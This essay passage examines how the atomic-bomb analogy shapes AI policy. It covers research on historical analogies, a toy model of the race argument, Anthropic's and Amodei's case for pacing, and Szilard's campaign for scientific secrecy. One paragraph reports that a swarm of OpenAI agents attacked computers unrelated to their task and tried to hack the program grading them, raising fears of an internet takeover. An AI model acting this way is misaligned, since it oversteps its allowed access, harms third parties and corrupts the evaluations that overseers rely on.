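Politicians often cite history to justify decisions they have already made, but the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argued in *Analogies at War* that analogies also shape how they think. In Khong's account, an analogy helps decision-makers define the situation they face, judge what is at stake and find a possible response. It then helps them rate the options by suggesting how likely each is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

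Khong's main case is the American escalation in Vietnam in 1965, when President Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against the North and then sent large numbers of ground troops to the South. The most influential analogy among Johnson's advisers was the Korean War. It led them to see the conflict as a communist northern state invading a southern one, and to think that American troops could save the South. It also made them wary of Chinese intervention, because China had entered the Korean War in 1950 when American forces advanced towards its border. Khong uses the analogy to explain why the administration intervened but rejected the heaviest attacks on the North.

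George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought the advisers were wrong to compare Vietnam to Korea. He preferred the comparison to the French defeat by Vietnamese communists at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and he pointed out that South Korea, unlike South Vietnam, had a stable government and faced a conventional invasion. His colleagues had an answer for each difference he raised, and Johnson sided with them.

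Khong's case is strongest on the form of the intervention. Motives such as anti-communism and fear of looking weak at home could have led Johnson to fight, but they explain less well why he chose limited escalation over the harsher plans he was offered. Khong also relied heavily on records of private meetings, where officials had less need to perform for the public.

Hardly any evidence of this quality exists for AI. Altman's 2015 email was private, but its case for building AI did not depend on the Manhattan Project. Claims about influence on governments are also hard to check. In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), a Chinese article whose title refers to the "trap" of the nuclear analogy, presents the idea as borrowed from Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison, who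 wanted to learn from nuclear arms control. But their best-known article on the subject appeared in October, three months after his call. Guterres may have known their views already, or he may have taken the idea from OpenAI's leaders, who had proposed such an agency in May.

### Experiments on historical analogies

Laboratory studies can isolate the effect of an analogy, but the decisions they use are invented or distant. In the best-known study, *Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981), 42 political science students read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. The versions differed in details that had no bearing on the right response. One recalled the Second World War, with a "blitzkrieg" and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Another recalled Vietnam, with a "quickstrike" and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary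 of state. Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful American response.

Gilovich found something similar among professionals. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Expertise may not protect AI experts from a bad comparison either. However, the samples were tiny, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the crisis study with a larger sample.

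Spellman and Holyoak studied how people assign roles once they have accepted an analogy. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to match the other participants to those in the Second World War. Many knew too little about that war, and only 42 gave answers that fitted the main analysis. Of these, 21 matched President Bush to Roosevelt and the United States to itself, while 13 matched Bush to Churchill and the United States to Britain. Only eight separated the leader from his country. The choice also affected other roles. Among students who found a match for Saudi Arabia, half of those who matched the United States to itself chose Britain, but none of those who matched the United States to Britain did.

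In a follow-up, 76 other students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War. All four were accurate, but their different emphases influenced the matches, within limits. One history stressed Churchill's personal leadership and America's supplies, in the hope that students would match Bush to Churchill but the United States to its own role in the 1940s. Most instead matched the United States to Britain, which kept Churchill paired with his own country. Of the 50 students who gave a single clear match for both Bush and the United States, 88 per cent matched them to a leader and that leader's own country.

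Even an accurate history of the bomb can steer how readers think about AI, which is a concern. A reader who knows the bomb mainly through Szilard will assign its roles to people and countries in AI differently from one who knows it through General Groves. Assigning one role also suggests others. Once readers compare China to Nazi Germany, they can easily compare an American AI company to the Manhattan Project, though nobody has argued for that comparison separately. Spellman and Holyoak did not ask what the United States should do about Iraq, so their results concern how people understand a situation, not which policy they choose.

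More recent experiments on policy have larger samples and mostly modest effects. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022), 132 mostly Belgian students read about one cause of the Second World War, either harshness at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich in 1938. They then read a fake newspaper article about American negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme and predicted Iran's behaviour. Students who had read about Versailles were much more pessimistic when the article described a tough American stance than when it described a conciliatory one. Those who had read about Munich were slightly more pessimistic when the stance was conciliatory.

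A repeat with 392 British participants barely showed this pattern in its averages. People were slightly more pessimistic about toughness, by almost the same amount whichever lesson they had read. Across four experiments, the average effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. It rose to about a quarter among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. If AI is similar, the bomb analogy should sway politicians and the public more than the people who train models. But expertise in today's models may not make anyone less susceptible to the analogy when the subject is superintelligence, which everybody knows little about.

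Analogies can also help leaders to persuade. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's response to a foreign policy problem. When the president justified it with a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than when he used none. An analogy worked better than an appeal to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. This suggests that a politician who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI gains some support, but probably no more than by citing expert advice. Sceptical audiences may not be persuaded at all, since they can reject an analogy by pointing to the differences, as Shulman and colleagues (2025) observe of analogies between conflicts.

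No published experiments seem to test whether comparing AI to the atomic bomb changes people's views on AI policy. The closest work is a 2018 survey in which researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, randomly gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they concluded that anyone who wants to communicate the dangers of such a race has to explain the policy trade-offs.

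A Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, which Axios reported in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), found that 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them, without any mention of history. When someone in AI cites the bomb to argue for racing, people may therefore be persuaded more by the existence of a rival than by the analogy.

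All these experiments also test the effect of brief exposure, usually to a page or two of text. An Anthropic employee who reads 900 pages of Rhodes and discusses them with colleagues gets far more exposure. This may have a larger effect, or such readers may already have thought this way.

### Other comparisons, other policies

The bomb is one of many things people compare AI to. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 such comparisons and listed the policy concerns each one highlights. He grouped the comparisons by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they can use it for or what side effects it has. *AI metaphor studies* (2025), from Making Science Public, lists several catalogues by later researchers.

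The choice of analogy can affect practical decisions, such as whether a company should publish its model weights. If AI is a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, the company should guard them. Maas says this analogy draws attention to proliferation and races between states. If AI is a field of science, the default is openness. Someone who thinks of AI as the new electricity will worry about who gets access and who profits, while someone who thinks of it as a product will ask whether it has passed its safety tests. Maas warns that product law can miss risks that arise during development, before there is anything to sell. Someone who only uses the bomb analogy may overlook the questions that the other analogies raise.

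Even a closer comparison can mislead. People debating whether to publish dangerous AI research sometimes compare it to computer security, where disclosing a flaw has usually helped defenders by letting them fix it. Maas points out that AI may exploit weaknesses in society that a software update can't fix, such as people's readiness to believe a forged video.

Maas also writes that, in a sense, a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This view is too lenient towards analogies that people use to make predictions. If someone infers from the Manhattan Project that a single government will own the first superintelligence, and several companies build it instead, the inference was wrong.

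The power of such comparisons is easy to exaggerate. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read a description of crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than people who read a description of it as a "virus", though most people favoured law and order in both cases. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor. A single word probably does little to change firmly held views. An analogy that officials have used for years to organise their work can have more effect. Maas gives the example of the American military's habit of treating the internet as a "space", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

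### Neustadt and May's remedy

Ernest May, a historian at Harvard, argued in 1973 that policymakers tend to seize on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing it. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), he and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed that decision-makers should sort their beliefs about the present situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume before using any analogy. Then they should write down how each analogy resembles the present situation and how it differs. The order matters because considering an analogy too early can lead people to mistake a presumption for a fact.

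Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to train a more powerful model. It knows that larger training runs have so far produced more capable models, and that rivals are planning larger runs too. It does not know how dangerous the next model will be or whether existing safety methods will work on it. The company may also presume that its rivals will not slow down if it does, that the first company to build superintelligence will gain a lasting advantage, and that it would use this advantage better than its rivals would.

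The bomb analogy mostly influences the presumptions. The cases are alike in that the refugee physicists also feared a rival and thought their own side would be the safer owner. The obvious differences are that the physicists worked for a government at war, and that a company can ask its rivals or a regulator for a common limit. Critics of the comparison list many more differences, but even these two show that the history cannot establish the presumption about rivals. It shows only that capable people once held a similar one, and that by the end of 1944 the evidence was against them.

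Neustadt and May supported their method with case studies, not experiments, and a group that has already made up its mind can fill in the lists to suit itself. As a partial safeguard, they offered a question they named after Russell Alexander, a public health expert. In 1976, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and planned to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. Alexander asked what new evidence would make them change the plan. He got no proper answer, and the government vaccinated about 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. An AI company that justifies its speed by the threat from a rival can ask what it would have to learn about the rival to slow down, and whether anyone is trying to find out.

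## Building it before a rival does

Late in 1943 General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, set up the Alsos mission, a small intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to building a bomb. Its findings are a good test of the race argument, because fear of Germany had brought many of the scientists into the project.

### The German bomb

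That fear was reasonable at the start. German chemists had discovered fission, the German Army began to organise uranium research in 1939, and by 1940 Germany controlled the Czech uranium mines and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) lists fear of the enemy among the reasons he found in Rhodes's book for making something so dangerous. He quotes Frisch and Peierls's 1940 memorandum to the British government. They thought a bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they also argued that Germany might be developing one, that no shelter would protect people from it, and that the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar weapon".

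Frisch and Peierls were arguing for deterrence, which is a weaker claim than the race argument because it required Britain to have a bomb soon after Germany, but not necessarily before it. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would inevitably build a bomb. He told an interviewer in 1969 that he had started taking sleeping pills that spring and had hardly missed a night since. By 1943 he was leading the British mission to the Manhattan Project. The physicist Victor Weisskopf and his colleague Hans Bethe were frightened enough to discuss kidnapping Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in German uranium research. In October 1942 Weisskopf suggested to Oppenheimer that someone seize Heisenberg during a visit to Switzerland.

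Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942. Early that year the German Army judged that uranium research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and it handed most of the work to civilians. After meeting Heisenberg that June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, was willing to fund research but not an industrial effort. The US Army took charge of the American project the same summer. Toby Ord (2022), a philosopher who studies existential risk, set out the scientific, engineering and political conditions for making a bomb, with examples of how different nations failed to meet them. Germany failed early on the engineering. Its physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Fermi's team had done by the end of 1942.

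In Strasbourg in late November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the Alsos mission's scientific work, spent several days reading papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left behind. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one in any reasonable time. Some officials in Washington suspected that the Germans had planted the papers, and Groves was not completely at ease until April 1945, when the mission seized most of Germany's uranium ore. Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer how wonderful it was that they would not have to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

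Work continued partly because Groves restricted the Alsos reports on Germany's bomb program, and most scientists at Los Alamos never saw them. Joseph Rotblat, who left the project, wrote four decades later that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Officials had other reasons to continue. James Byrnes, an adviser, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project spent so much money and produced nothing.

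The government had also never seen Germany as the only target. In May 1943, when a German bomb still looked possible, the committee that oversaw the project discussed the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as the best target for the first bomb. The race with Germany therefore explains many scientists' decisions to join better than it explains their government's actions. The scientists who had joined because of Germany had made no arrangement for stopping if there was no German bomb, and the funding, the plants and the plans for using the bomb did not depend on whether one existed.

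### Reasons that do not need a rival

Most of the other reasons in Tallarita's essay would still have applied after the fall of Strasbourg. One is inevitability. Rhodes wrote in a later foreword that the scientists had no "evil machinery" they could have hidden from the generals, only a new insight into how the world works. Tallarita points out that this makes it pointless to ask whether to build the bomb, since somebody will build it anyway. He thinks people are extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is technically possible, for some of the same reasons.

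He may be right about superintelligence in the long run. But Germany had excellent physicists and a head start and still did not build a bomb, which is evidence against inevitability on any particular timetable. Common Dreams, contrary to Tallarita, concludes that scientists had considerable influence and agency. But they had much more influence in getting the bomb started than in trying to stop it.

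States also want nuclear weapons for prestige. Tallarita takes this point from two people Rhodes cites, the scholar Anne Harrington de Santana and the Australian diplomat Richard Butler. Butler, who spent much of his career on non-proliferation, found that the nuclear powers had completely failed to persuade other countries that only the nuclear powers' security justified having these weapons. The race argument has the same weakness, since a Chinese official can use it as easily as an American one.

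Tallarita's most personal explanation is disbelief. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in the atom could destroy the earth, but he did not think it likely to happen. Tallarita admits to something similar. He read Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence in 2015 and has worried his friends about it ever since, but he has not changed his life in any meaningful way. Disbelief can also hold a project back. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) quotes a 1942 letter in which the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov complained to Stalin that sceptics' main objection to work on uranium was that success would be too good to be true, because nature is seldom kind to man.

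### The argument in numbers

The race argument is easier to judge when each of its assumptions has a symbol. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to race one rival.

- q is the chance that the rival builds the technology if the developer abstains.
- r is the chance that the rival is still first if the developer joins.
- Hr is the harm if the rival is first.
- Hs is the harm if the developer is first.
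- k is the factor by which haste raises the harm, so 1 means that haste makes no difference.

If the developer abstains, the expected harm is q × Hr, since there is no harm if nobody builds the technology. If the developer joins, somebody certainly builds it. Joining lowers the expected harm only if

k × [r × Hr + (1 − r) × Hs] < q × Hr

The numbers in this table are invented. In every row Hr is 30 and Hs is 15, so the developer is right to think it is the safer owner.

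| Case | q | r | k | Harm if it abstains | Harm if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rival, harmless haste | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 27 | 21 |
| Strong rival, harmful haste | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 27 | 29.4 |
| Weak rival, harmless haste | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 15 | 16.5 |

In the top row, joining leaves a 0.4 chance of a harm of 30 and a 0.6 chance of a harm of 15. The expected harm is 21, so the developer should join. If the race makes everyone careless enough to raise the harm by 40 per cent, joining becomes the worse choice. The choice changes at a rise of about 29 per cent, which is a small increase when people are cutting corners.

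In the less obvious case, the rival is weak, so the developer would almost certainly win the race, and haste does no damage. Joining still does more harm than abstaining, because it ensures that someone builds a technology the rival alone had only an even chance of building.

Joining the race helps if the rival is certain to build the technology, haste does no harm, and the developer is the safer owner and has any chance of winning. But joining never lowers the harm if the developer is no safer than its rival. A person who makes the race argument therefore has to believe that the rival is likely to succeed, that their own side would do less damage, and that the harm added by racing won't cancel out that benefit.

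The refugee physicists had good reason to hold the first two beliefs in 1940. By the end of 1944, q was close to zero for Germany, so the argument could justify the bomb only if the rival was now the Soviet Union.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats q as a fixed fact about the rival, but joining can change it. Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project top priority only after Hiroshima, and Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviets much of the American design. The Manhattan Project helped to start a race with the Soviet Union, though the race it was meant to win did not exist. The formula also ignores the technology's benefits, which matter much more for AI than for the bomb. Finally, it treats joining as a single decision, although a developer can join and later stop.

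The argument for building a technology before a rival does fits a country better than a company. When several companies are competing, q, the chance that a rival builds it anyway, may be close to 1 whatever any one of them does. But adding one more company may not much reduce the chance that a careless competitor wins, and it adds to the pressure on all of them to hurry.

The biggest omission is an agreement between rivals. Suppose both sides in the top row promise not to build the technology. The expected harm is then 30 times the chance that the rival cheats and succeeds, which is less than the 21 from racing as long as that chance is below 70 per cent. On these invented numbers, even an unreliable agreement would be better than a race, provided the rival would sign one.

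Whether rivals race to build AI depends on what each side wants. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with four quantities: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In two of the model's four possible outcomes, both sides pause or both race. In "Trust", both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its supply of chips does not end it.

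The hydrogen bomb is a better historical test of the argument for building first than the German bomb, because the rival was real. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a commentary on Rhodes's book about the weapon, argues that the comparison fits AI because the United States again has a powerful new technology and a communist rival, secrets leak, and computing power is a bottleneck, as it was for the bomb's designers around 1950.

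Two of the scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought that other countries could detect a test, and that America's stock of fission bombs would be enough to retaliate if a country cheated. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later argued that waiting would have been fairly safe, because the United States could have started after a Soviet test and caught up before the Soviet Union had a useful arsenal.

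Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was much less hopeful. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness, and gone ahead either way. York and Sakharov can both be right, since restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme but might still have done the United States little harm. The formula leaves out that possibility because it assumes that the harm depends on who is first, which may not have mattered very much with the hydrogen bomb.

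### Companies and governments in the race

Anthropic has made the race argument in almost exactly these terms. Lawfare quotes the company describing its existence as "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The company is asserting that q is high and that Hs is lower than Hr, but it does not address haste. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, calls the result a paradox. He observes that the people most frightened of AI are building it as fast as they can because they fear someone else will build it first.

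Amodei adds to the simple argument the claim that a careful company can make its competitors safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which such a company publishes its safety methods and attracts the best staff, which pushes competitors to copy it. He insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the model's terms, he expects Anthropic's participation to lower Hr as well as the rival's chance of winning. If participation cut Hr from 30 to 20 in the case with harmful haste, joining would give 23.8 against 27 for abstaining, and the developer should join after all.

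There is some evidence that competitors copy Anthropic's safety commitments. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI soon made the same commitment. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages others to do both. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a related charge by the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who said in a debate that if a company known for its fear of AI is building it, that makes it okay for anybody to build it. The whole dispute depends on whether Anthropic has done more to make its competitors careful or to hurry them, and nobody has measured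 this.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take over building superintelligence within a few years, much as it had taken over building the bomb. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental tasks. It also wanted the government to give AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and to prioritise their supplies under defence rules. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission gave hardly any evidence that China was racing towards AGI.

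The commission treated an American success as a benefit and did not weigh its dangers. That amounts to setting Hs to zero and k to 1, which reduces the condition to r < q. The country should then join whenever joining makes the rival less likely to win, as it almost always does. Most of the difference between this version and Anthropic's comes from the commission leaving out what could go wrong at home.

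Early in 2025, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, spoke of the start of "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original project had enriched its uranium. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that described the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train AI systems that would speed up research.

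Genesis uses AI for science and leaves the most capable models in the hands of private companies, which is not what the commission had asked for. The department already runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, so it hardly needed an analogy to think of using them. The name conveys to the public how important the project is supposed to be, but there is little sign that the history shaped its design.

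### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumption behind a race to superintelligence also makes the race extremely dangerous. In their account, a government would race only if it believed that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it succeeds. A technology that powerful would also be very hard to control, especially in a hurry, and whoever did control it could escape democratic checks.

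"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will, so good information about the rival can be enough to stop the race. It wouldn't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

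Their logic seems sound, but it applies only if governments share their view of the danger. Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax", as The New Indian Express reports, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he believes both, he does not prefer mutual restraint to victory, and the two countries are not in a trust dilemma, even if they ought to be.

Haydn Belfield questions the evidence that a rival is racing. In his 2022 essay comparing his readers to Szilard and Ellsberg, he argued that both men had helped speed up an arms race against an opponent who was barely competing. Szilard's opponent was Germany, and Ellsberg's was the Soviet Union. As an analyst at RAND in the late 1950s, Ellsberg believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and some in the US Air Force thought it might have hundreds. In the autumn of 1961 he learned that it had four, while the United States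 had about 40.

Someone who believes in the AI race can reply that two earlier false alarms don't make this one false too. The hydrogen bomb race was real, and Chinese AI companies release their models publicly, so confirming that they exist doesn't take an intelligence operation like the Alsos mission. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is a much closer race than the one between the Manhattan Project and Germany's bomb program.

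Belfield's warning still applies to judgements about the rival's aims. A Chinese company that sells good models a few months behind the Americans is not necessarily part of a national drive for superintelligence, just as German work on reactors was not a bomb programme. Anyone can check the quality of the company's models on a leaderboard, but finding out whether there is a national drive requires intelligence about budgets, plans and what Chinese leaders believe. The errors about Germany and the missiles arose in this kind of intelligence.

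Others doubt how much harm a rival's victory would do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how having a slightly better AI system would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. The first objection implies a lower Hr and the second a higher Hs, and either change can be enough to reverse the model's result.

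### Amodei's essays on pacing

In September 2026 Amodei, the best-known supporter of Anthropic's bet, argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI, by one company or by agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". The quoted clause refers to the factor k, which Anthropic's earlier statement had left out.

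Amodei gave two reasons for changing his emphasis. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those dangers.

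His plan had three steps: outside evaluators at every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wanted to keep China from overtaking the United States, with tighter chip controls and better protection against model theft. The New Indian Express objects that he was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

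The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company supported the proposal within days, but the governments did not. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to keep America's monopoly. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought the clash between a fearful industry and fearless governments looked a lot like the one between Oppenheimer and Truman.

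Amodei's wording may have made an agreement harder to reach. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser noted that Amodei had called China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" while asking for its cooperation. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to work with it against a common threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) sees a more basic obstacle. He thinks China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Butler had met the same resentment of second-place status among countries without nuclear weapons.

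Nuclear history plays only a small part in Amodei's argument. According to The New Indian Express, the September essay offers SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited missiles in the 1970s, as a model for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. SALT is a precedent for how to slow down, but Amodei's reasons for slowing down come from the behaviour of current models. His precedent for the evaluators is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. When he explains in the November essay why Anthropic builds AI and why it should now slow down, he mentions Adam Smith's invisible hand but not the Manhattan Project. He admires Rhodes's book and may well have had the project in mind, but none of the reasons he gives depend on it.

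Alongside the November essay, Anthropic delayed training its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use it to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human values and intentions). He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

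Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that its October filing for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing would be a legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to do the company serious harm, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

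In the model, a delay by one company alone can make things slightly worse unless it improves safety a lot or persuades others to follow. In the invented case with harmful haste, racing gives an expected harm of 29.4. Suppose one company's pause lowers k from 1.4 to 1.35 but raises its rival's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.5. Expected harm then rises to about 30.4. If both sides pause, the rival's chance stays at 0.4 and expected harm falls to about 28.4. Amodei seems to accept this limit on unilateral delay, since he presented the delay as a step towards a law that would bind every frontier company.

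He also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The physicists of 1944 never had such a condition. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would discover this or why it would then stop. The condition also concerns the safety of Anthropic's own work, not the strength of its rivals, so learning that China was nowhere near superintelligence would not trigger it.

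## Secrecy and publication

A developer that fears a rival can try to slow it down by not publishing results the rival could use. Szilard urged other physicists to do this before any government had a bomb programme.

### Szilard's embargo

In 1935 Szilard suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that most people would think this premature until it was too late. Britain's leading physicists thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work, and they found scientific secrecy alien. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 paper by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs Szilard's later campaign for secrecy from letters, cables and interviews.

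When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep quiet about work on it. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming there would be one and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was likely to look for neutrons from fission. Szilard said only that he might cable in a few weeks to propose that nobody publish on the subject. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about the fission work at Columbia and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

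The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Teller then persuaded Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish. When he heard of the French article, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases.

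On 31 March Szilard's group sent Paris a detailed plan in a telegram signed by Victor Weisskopf. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

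Joliot-Curie discussed the plan at length with his team. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he could not imagine every laboratory obeying a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. Neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to support it. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it expected much sooner than a bomb. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the French discovery first. Joliot-Curie cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

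Szilard had more success the following year, when he needed only American cooperation. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, but Americans had not. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. By his own account he also used the threat of publishing it, and Einstein wrote in a letter for the White House that the paper would appear unless someone held it back. Szilard wanted the government's uranium committee to organise secrecy, and he proposed extra pay for young physicists, who could not build reputations without publishing. In April an admiral told the scientists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

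In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissile element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Other scientists, some of them from Britain, protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by post and decided which to withhold. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, well over a year before the United States entered the war.

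### The graphite measurement

The most famous withheld result concerned graphite, a form of carbon. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily, and it must absorb very few neutrons itself. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper, but the head of their department took Szilard's side and Fermi did not publish.

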